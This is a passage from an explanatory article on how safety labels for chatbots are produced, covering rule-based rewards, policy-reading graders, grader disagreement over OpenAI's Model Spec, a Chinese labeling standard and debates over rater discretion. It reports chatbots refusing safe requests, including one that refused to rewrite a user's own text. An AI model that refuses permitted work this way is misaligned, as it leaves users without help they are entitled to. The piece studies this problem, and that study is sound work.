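If φ₁ to φₙ are the probabilities and w₁ to wₙ the weights, then

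total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

The researchers don't choose the weights by hand. For each training prompt, a model generates one ideal response, two flawed ones and one with disallowed content. The policy determines their order, and a computer searches for weights that reproduce it by minimizing

max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response − total reward of the better one)

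averaged over all pairs. The loss on a pair is zero once the better response leads by at least 1 point. With only about 20 weights for each type of response, this takes a few minutes on a laptop. When Mu and colleagues tried weights chosen by hand, the chatbot generally refused more safe requests.

To see the formula at work, suppose the policy requires an answer to the shopkeeper, and the fitted weights are +2 for complying, −2 for refusing and −1 for being judgmental:

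| Response | Complies | Refuses | Judgmental | Rule-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of shoplifting methods | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 |
| Polite refusal | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.05 | −1.95 |

The list leads by 3.84. If training on outdated labels had made the reward model favor the refusal by 0.36, the list would still lead by 3.48.

### How accurate are the yes/no graders?

The method needs few human labels. Researchers labeled 518 responses by hand to tune and check the grader's prompts: 268 to requests that the model should answer, 132 to requests that called for a firm refusal, and 118 for a gentler one. For comparison, the human raters in the same project were asked for four scored responses to each of nearly 5,900 prompts. Accuracy on the 518 depended heavily on the size of the grader:

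| Grader | Training compute, relative to the largest | Average accuracy per proposition |
|---|---|---|
| Extra small | about 0.001% | 43.8% |
| Small | about 0.1% | 68.1% |
| Medium | about 0.5% | 74.8% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% |

The smallest grader did worse than a coin toss. The largest was comparable in size to GPT-4, so current models would probably do better.

A grader that is highly accurate on each proposition can still make mistakes when a ranking depends on several. If a ranking depends on five propositions, and the grader gets each right 93.6% of the time independently, it will get all five right 72% of the time. For the medium grader, this falls to 23%. In practice, many errors won't change the ranking, because a response that clearly refuses will rank low for the shopkeeper whether or not the grader notices its apology. The weights also help, because a small mistake in a weighted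 sum can leave the ranking unchanged, whereas a single "yes" on the DICES form decided the overall rating.

Researchers still have to write instructions for a model grader, find mistakes and revise, much as they do with human raters. Mu and colleagues repeated this cycle several times for some propositions. Once revised, a grading prompt applies to every response at once, whereas revising a guideline for human raters doesn't change the labels they have already given. The chatbot trained with the model grader refused fewer safe requests than one trained on human safety labels.

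Splitting the judgment still leaves the hardest part of the policy to a single decision about what type of response the request calls for. Someone or something must make that decision before the rules can rank a response. If the system classifies the shopkeeper's question as a request for criminal advice, the yes/no answers stay the same but the ranking reverses. Mu and colleagues used automatic labels for this decision. Human labels matched them on 96% of the prompts marked for a gentle refusal, 90% of those marked for a firm one, and 85% of those marked for an answer.

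Some of the statements are vague too. Mu and colleagues define judgmental language as language that criticizes the user's request or values, but "I can't help, because shoplifting is illegal" might be read as criticism or as a statement of fact. They acknowledge that the method works best when researchers can describe the desired behavior in explicit statements that are easy to judge.

### Graders that read the policy

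Newer graders read a written policy each time they label something, so a developer can change the policy without retraining the grader. In October 2025, OpenAI released two such models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes them as trained to reason from a user-supplied policy. They have no default policy, so *AprielGuard* (2025), which compared several safety models, had to supply one to test them. Nvidia's Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B, described in *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), also accepts custom policies.

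Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that developers can put a new rule into effect in hours instead of weeks. This addresses outdated labels because, after a revision, the developer can rerun the grader on the old data without first finding the affected items.

On OpenAI's internal test, the larger model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that the test supplies several policies at once and counts an item as correct only if the model matches the gold label for every one, so accuracy on each policy can be much higher than the overall score. If errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy with five policies, or about 93% with ten. Some of the answers marked wrong could also be defensible readings of the policies.

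These graders also have practical limits. According to TechInformed, OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on a large set of labels can do better on some complex risks, and that reading a policy for every item takes time and computing power. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models when developers have too few examples to train a good classifier, or when explainable labels matter more than speed. Developers still need human gold labels to check the grader, and for some risks they may need thousands more labels to train a better classifier.

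A grader can't recover details that the policy leaves out. *CourtGuard* reproduces the policy that its researchers gave to Llama Guard 4, Meta's safety classifier. One rule is that models "should not create content that enables or encourages non-violent crimes." A list of shoplifting methods might enable theft, and the rule doesn't mention content meant to prevent it. The matching rule on violent crime also bans content that "excuses" it. A grader that applies both rules literally would allow an essay excusing tax fraud, while one that treats the omission as accidental would flag it.

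Giving every item to the same grader would remove the differences between raters without making the rule any clearer. If a fifth of the labels come from people who misread a rule, the rest still counteract those errors in training the reward model, but if one grader produces all the labels and misreads the rule, no other labels counteract its errors. The researchers interviewed by Harvey and colleagues found that AI annotators tended to make fewer errors than people, but that the AI errors were often harder to explain.

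### Do graders agree about what a specification requires?

Researchers can test how much interpretation a policy requires by giving the same text to several graders. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues did this with OpenAI's Model Spec in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in conversations with users. They then gave language models random pairs of these values and had them write requests that force a choice between the two. One request was for a thrilling story, without any moral lesson, about two 14-year-olds who shoplift expensive gadgets.

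The researchers measured how much responses differed across twelve chatbots from four companies. Three models then graded the responses from OpenAI's five chatbots. Each grader used the full Model Spec to label responses as compliant, noncompliant, or ambiguous. The researchers counted noncompliant and ambiguous responses as problematic.

| Grader | Responses marked problematic | Agreement with Claude 4 Sonnet | Agreement with o3 |
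|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.1% | – | 67.5% |
| o3 | 35.5% | 67.5% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.5% | 72.4% | 76.8% |

Across 5,000 responses, the three graders had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42. Claude was the strictest overall. Between Claude and o3, the figures imply that only Claude objected to about 22.5% of responses and only o3 objected to about 10%. Making Claude uniformly more lenient would therefore not bring the two into agreement, because o3 would still object to responses that Claude accepts.

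The researchers read examples and concluded that most of the conflicts came from different interpretations of the Spec, not from oversights. In one case, a user asked how a bank assesses loan applicants, and the chatbot gave a simplified educational example. Claude labeled the response compliant, but O3 classified it as financial advice, which needs a disclaimer under the Spec. In another, a user asked the chatbot to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of the Holocaust in slang and emojis for friends, and it declined. Gemini classified the refusal as a reasonable objection of the kind a conscientious employee might raise. Claude labeled it a violation because the Spec lets users transform text they provide. The label for this refusal depends on which of the two rules takes priority.

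Interpretation also affects how many failures a developer finds. On the requests where OpenAI's chatbots diverged most, all five broke the Spec 9.7% of the time according to a majority of the graders. If one grader's objection is enough to mark a response as problematic, the figure rises to 49.4%.

The researchers designed these requests to be difficult, so graders would probably agree more often on ordinary ones, as other models did on the BeaverTails conversations in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. The three graders and the version of the Spec they used are also out of date. Better models may misread the rules less often, but they would still have to choose between two conflicting rules when the text doesn't rank them.

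Zhang, Sleight and colleagues suggest using such conflicts to find principles that need a definition, an example or an explicit exception. This would make graders useful before human labeling begins. A developer could have several models apply a draft guideline to thousands of requests, then pilot the disputed ones with human raters. Finding gaps this way would be much cheaper than discovering them in finished labels.

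The method finds only the gaps that make graders disagree. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defense, all of OpenAI's chatbots refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some added safety advice, while others only refused. All of them passed the compliance check because the Spec didn't make clear that one kind of refusal was better. Graders with similar training may also misread the Spec in the same way, and the method would miss the error because they would agree.

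### China's standard for labeling rules

A Chinese national standard addresses what a labeling guideline should contain. *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the national standards body, took effect on November 1, 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei's cloud business helped draft it. Its introduction lists incomplete labeling rules among the ways labeling can create new risks.

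Organizations that follow the standard write one set of rules for labels that teach a model to do tasks and another for labels that make its responses safer. The rules must cover the goal, data format, method and measures of quality. For requests that involve a safety risk, they must explain how to respond, with examples. They must also show raters how to recognize an incorrect label.

The standard also covers some of how raters apply the rules. Raters must pass a test before they start, and must retrain and take another test when the rules change significantly. The draft, SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), required only periodic retraining. When raters disagree, an arbitrator makes the final decision and the organization keeps a record of it. For each corrected label, the organization must record the old and new content, who wrote each, and when. It doesn't have to record which version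 of the rules either person used, so the records would not directly show whether a correction fixed a mistake or reflected a new rule.

The designation GB/T means the labeling standard is recommended, not binding. It may still carry weight because a companion standard, which supports the registration of generative AI services, refers developers to it, according to a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The translators of the 2024 draft note that "safety" there includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

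An assessor mostly checks whether the required parts are present. The standard has no test of whether two raters would understand a rule the same way, so a vague guideline with an example in every required place could pass. The standard's safety examples are clear cases. In one, a user asks how to download pirated software, and the model should refuse, explain that piracy is illegal and suggest lawful alternatives. The standard doesn't include a less clear case, such as a software company asking how pirates distribute its products.

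## When should a guideline leave room for judgment?

A developer can settle almost any disputed request by adding a sentence to its guideline, but people who study labeling disagree about whether it should. One side wants the developer to decide what counts as harmful and raters to apply that decision. The other side argues that harm is partly a matter of values, and that uniform labels can hide that one group's values prevailed over another's.

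### The case for a single rule

If a shopkeeper asks a chatbot about shoplifting methods, and 60 of 100 raters would answer while 40 would refuse, no reply satisfies them all. A chatbot that chose at random would treat identical shopkeepers differently. The chatbot will therefore follow some raters' view over others', whether or not the guideline covers the question. A written rule makes the developer responsible for the outcome, and if the rule is public, people who dislike it can argue against it. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as part of making AI that more people can "understand, and help shape".

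Röttger and colleagues found that raters with little guidance fall back on their own values. Without a rule, then, the labels depend on whom the vendor happened to hire, and they don't record whose values those were.

The argument against a written rule is that it favors one view without showing that the view is right. A small policy team may be deciding for users whose lives it knows little about. Once raters apply the rule consistently, the labels don't show that anyone objected to it, and the high agreement makes a contested decision look obvious.

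### The case for keeping disagreement

In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked people of different ethnic backgrounds to rate AI-generated images. In one case involving the n-word, every Black annotator labeled the image safe and every other annotator labeled it unsafe. A majority vote would give "unsafe" in most rater pools and "safe" in a mostly Black one, and either result would look like a fact about the image. This is only one case, and with about 32 ratings per image and five ethnic groups, probably only six or seven of the raters were Black. Still, such a complete split is unlikely to come from carelessness.

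Better voting methods may not resolve contradictions between safety labels. Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant, in *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, tested ways of merging labels from demographically diverse raters. Merging left the contradictions in place and erased differences between groups defined by more than one characteristic, such as race and gender together.

Those who favor a single rule can reply that a record of disagreement doesn't determine how the chatbot should respond. The developer still has to choose whose votes count, and a pool of paid raters doesn't represent the chatbot's users. Counting every vote equally is also a rule, and it usually favors the largest group.

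Much disagreement also has nothing to do with values. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that people answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If all raters hold the same view of a request but each records the opposite label with probability e, two answers from the same rater conflict with probability 2e(1 − e). This equals 0.25 when e is about 0.15. At that error rate, even a request on which everyone agrees would show a split of roughly 85 to 15, and five raters would be unanimous less than half the time. A developer who treated every minority vote as a minority view would therefore mistake many labeling errors for real disagreement.

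Both sides have reason to object to a vague guideline whose gaps raters fill without telling anyone. They disagree about who has the authority to fill those gaps, and the answer plausibly depends on the question. Deciding whether to believe a user who claims to own a shop means deciding how much risk to accept, and the developer is answerable for that decision. But members of a group may know better than the developer whether a word demeans them.

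### Consensus, conflict and indifference

A developer needs to know where the guideline leaves a choice before deciding who should make it. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to find out. The paper borrows the idea of discretion from law, where a judge has discretion if the legal rules don't determine the decision.

Their method starts with a list of principles and a pair of responses, A and B. Each principle gets a score of +1 if A follows it better, −1 if B does, and 0 if neither does. The pair then falls into one of three cases:

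- **Consensus:** at least one score isn't zero, and all the nonzero scores have the same sign. The principles determine the better response.
- **Conflict:** at least one principle favors A and at least one favors B. The rater has to decide which matters more.
- **Indifference:** every score is zero. The rater can choose either response, and no principle on the list explains the choice.

Here is one example of each for the shopkeeper's question, using three of the principles from the study:

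| Response A | Response B | Be helpful | Be non-threatening | Avoid harm | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of common shoplifting methods | The same list, with a threat to report the user | 0 | +1 | 0 | Consensus on A |
| List of common shoplifting methods | Polite refusal | +1 | 0 | −1 | Conflict |
| List with bullet points | The same list with numbers | 0 | 0 | 0 | Indifference |

In one example from Anthropic's data, the criteria for a good response conflicted. A user asked how to persuade a friend to become an atheist. One response asked whether the user understood how belief in God could be good for the friend, and did better on balancing both sides and avoiding harm. The other asked how the user wanted to go about the persuasion, and did better on being helpful and obedient. The rater chose the first, but the label doesn't record why.

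A developer can't easily eliminate both conflict and indifference by changing its principles. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles reduces indifference but tends to create more conflicts. Making principles more specific reduces conflict but may leave more pairs that no principle covers.

### How often raters had a choice

Buyl and colleagues applied this method to the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 data and to PKU-SafeRLHF. Neither dataset came with a complete list of the principles behind it, so they used 21 starting statements from Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project that gathered principles for chatbots from the public. GPT-4o judged separately for each principle which response followed it better, and could choose neither.

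The principles conflicted in about 15–20% of pairs. The rest were cases of consensus or indifference. Where there was consensus on the better response, human raters had still chosen the other one 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU's. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary.

That word is too strong if it suggests that raters broke their own guidelines. They had never seen this list, which GPT-4o applied after they had finished their work. Anthropic had asked its raters to use their own ideas of harm and had not given them a list.

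The same measurement for other judges helps show what the percentages mean:

| Judge | Went against consensus, Anthropic's data | Went against consensus, PKU's data |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Two reward models trained on the human choices | 21.8% and 22.9% | 13.6% and 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |

GPT-4o's near-perfect score means little, because it was agreeing with its own reading of the principles. Claude and DeepSeek disagreed with that reading much more often, which suggests that part of the human figure reflects GPT-4o's interpretation. The language models could also decline to choose, while people had to pick a response even when they saw little difference.

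The method also affects the figures. Consensus can rest on a single principle, as in the first row of the shopkeeper table, so a rater who thinks that principle unimportant counts as arbitrary. Two principles on the list also contradict each other, since one puts the common good above individual preferences and the other puts individual liberty above collective welfare. A different list would produce a different rate of conflict.

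When principles conflicted, the raters' choices showed an approximate order of priorities that nobody had written down. In Anthropic's data, raters most often favored rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though they didn't favor any principle every time. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked low, as one would expect in a task about harm.

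It is less clear whether a chatbot inherits that order. Buyl and colleagues measured how often two judges rank a pair of principles in opposite order. On Anthropic's data, the two reward models differed from the human raters on 14% and 21% of pairs, but the chatbots trained with those reward models differed on 71% and 44%. Before that training, the chatbots had differed on 69% and 39%, so the training hardly changed how they judged. The first chatbot also went against consensus 67% of the time, which is worse than chance. It may simply have been bad at comparing responses, so its ranking is weak evidence of its priorities.

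The method would be more informative if a developer used its own guideline and raters who had read it. If raters then chose against consensus, they either made a mistake or don't accept a rule. Frequent conflicts would show which rules need a ranking. In cases of indifference, the developer could let raters declare a tie, since a forced choice adds only noise or personal taste.

### Do principles always need interpretation?

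Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, draws on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, to argue that no list of principles can remove the need for judgment. Even a clear principle can leave open which facts of a case matter, how broadly to read the principle, and how much weight to give it against others. For example, "Help people prevent crime" is easy to understand, but it doesn't settle whether a worried parent asking how teenagers hide drugs counts as preventing crime.

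If the list doesn't determine the label, something else must, perhaps a line in the raters' instructions, a tie-breaking rule, a majority vote, or a later stage of training. Razeghi worries that the finished label doesn't show which of these determined it. A dataset can then appear to follow its published principles even though something else determined its labels.

This argument shows that rules will always need interpretation, but not how often people's interpretations will differ. The detailed guidelines in the hate-speech experiment produced high agreement even on divisive posts, so people can interpret the same instructions in much the same way. The argument also doesn't show that raters should have more freedom. Razeghi asks for discretion to be consistent, traceable and open to criticism, with a record of why one principle overrode another. A developer could meet that demand with a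 strict guideline and a good log of rulings.

The comparison with courts supports the same demand. Judges have discretion too, and Buyl and colleagues regard some discretion as necessary in any system of rules. But judges usually give reasons, other courts can review their decisions, and precedents build up slowly enough for people to notice mistakes. A rater picks a label without giving reasons, and once a model has learned from it, that label can affect millions of conversations. Buyl and colleagues also compare current practice to a "kangaroo court", a sham trial, but their data can't support that charge because they tested the raters against a law the raters had never been given.

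Razeghi also points out that a choice between two fixed responses leaves out other things a chatbot might do. When a request is unclear, the best reply may be a question, such as "Are you asking so you can train your staff?" A rater who sees only a list of methods and a refusal can't record a preference for asking. Letting raters propose a third response might reduce some disagreements about whether to refuse.

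### What raters write when they can explain themselves

Wang and colleagues' image study shows what raters consider when a form gives them space to explain. The researchers took 1,000 prompts and images from a dataset of attempts to make image generators produce harmful pictures. They recruited 637 annotators, balanced across gender, three age groups and five ethnic groups, and each rated about 50 images. Annotators scored how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it, and chose reasons such as violence or stereotyping. They could also add comments, and left 5,372.

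Many comments were about things the categories didn't cover. Fear was the most frequently mentioned emotion, with 233 mentions, many of them about images the annotator had marked as not harmful. Some annotators took a distorted face as a sign of pain, while others saw only a technical fault. Annotators also judged the prompts, although their instructions were to concentrate on the images. One wrote that a prompt was racist but the resulting image less so. The same confusion about what is being labeled affects chatbot ratings.

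On a scale from 0 to 4, White annotators rated harm to themselves at 0.70 on average and harm to others at 1.04. For Black annotators, the averages were 1.09 and 1.23. The instructions didn't specify who the "others" were, so one annotator may have pictured the general public and another a vulnerable child. Annotators may instead have pictured the same people but disagreed about how sensitive those people are.

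Wang and colleagues ask for more flexible guidelines, with room for comments and examples of how different cultures interpret an image. They also consider structure essential, and present the comments as a supplement to policy-based evaluation. Some of their recommendations would make guidelines more precise. For example, separating harm to oneself from harm to others, or image quality from safety, would leave annotators less to interpret.

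The comments don't represent all the annotators equally. A third of the annotators wrote none, while 90 wrote more than 20 each, supplying at least 35% of the total. The images were also meant to be provocative. The study is therefore better evidence of what a form can miss than of how often that happens.

### Fixing some rules and recording other views

A developer doesn't have to choose one approach for a whole project. It can fix the rule on questions it has decided, and record the spread of opinion on questions it hasn't:

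| Question | Has the developer decided? | What raters do | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the chatbot believe a user who claims to own a shop? | Yes | Apply the rule, whatever they think of it | One label and the guideline version |
| Does a joke about punctual Germans demean them? | No | Give their own opinion | Every vote, with the rater's reason |

Röttger and colleagues would call the first task prescriptive and the second descriptive. The two tasks need separate instructions and different measures of quality, since penalizing raters for disagreeing with the majority would distort data meant to record their opinions.

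Measuring opinion also takes more votes. If 60% of five raters find the joke harmless, the standard error is about 22 percentage points, so the result is only weak evidence that most people would agree. With 100 raters it is about 5 points. A developer can't collect 100 votes on every request, but many requests raise the same question, so it can ask about typical cases instead. Asking 100 people about 50 such cases takes 5,000 judgments, while having two people label each of 10,000 requests takes 20,000.

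Xu and Jurgens describe several ways to train on such votes. A classifier can learn the share of people who would call a text harmful instead of the majority's verdict. Another method, jury learning, predicts how individual annotators would vote, so a developer can choose the members of a simulated jury. The developer still decides whose opinion counts, but has to do so openly. Xu and Jurgens also caution that a person's demographic group doesn't reliably predict that person's labels, which is a reason to keep individual votes and not only group averages.

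Even if the votes are kept, training a chatbot on a 60–40 split still pushes it towards the majority's answer, so someone has to decide how it should respond when raters disagree. The developer might have it answer with a caveat or ask a question, or might let the businesses that use it choose a stricter or looser setting. Once the developer has decided, the question belongs in the first row of the table, and raters can apply the new rule. The recorded votes still show who disagreed, which is useful if the developer later reconsiders.

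### OpenAI's move towards values

In October 2026, OpenAI changed how much its public Model Spec leaves to judgment. The updated Spec has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wants models to rely on these values when instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining under human oversight. It also retired most of the Spec's detailed guidance on style. Style should now adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's summary of the announcement, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

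The change is smaller for harm than for style. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits where people need protection. Mowshowitz finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The absolute prohibitions are the same, and the five values are still rules for how the model acts, whereas Anthropic emphasizes its model's character. Mowshowitz also objects to how OpenAI described what it removed, because the deletions included instructions to love humanity and be curious, which are more than matters of style.

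The Spec also limits the model's judgment. The model may point out consequences that a user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually want as the user's decision. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and it is exploring new training methods to teach the values.

Any effect on labeling has to be inferred. The first Spec was partly a guide for raters and drew on documents OpenAI already used for training with human feedback, according to the May 2024 draft, reposted as OpenAI's *LLM Specification*. If the raters' guideline follows the new Spec, raters will probably disagree more about which of two acceptable answers is better, because they will have fewer rules on tone and format. Old comparisons that penalized an answer only for its style could also become outdated. Refusal labels should change less, since the firm limits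 remain.

Raters might also need to see more of each conversation. A response can't match a user's preferences unless the model has some evidence of them, and a rater without the same evidence can't tell whether the response matches them. Showing raters past chats or saved memories would help, but it would reduce users' privacy.

The five values could also produce more conflicts of the kind Buyl and colleagues describe, because broad values apply to more pairs of responses than narrow rules do. In the shopkeeper's case, faithfulness to intent favors the list of methods, while harm minimization could favor leaving some of them out. The Spec's older example about deterring theft settled that case, but a rater with only the values would have to weigh the two against each other.

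It is also possible that little will change for raters. OpenAI can keep detailed internal instructions while publishing a shorter document, or give more of the grading to language models. To measure how much the detail matters, it could have two similar groups of raters label the same responses, one using the old instructions and the other using the new.
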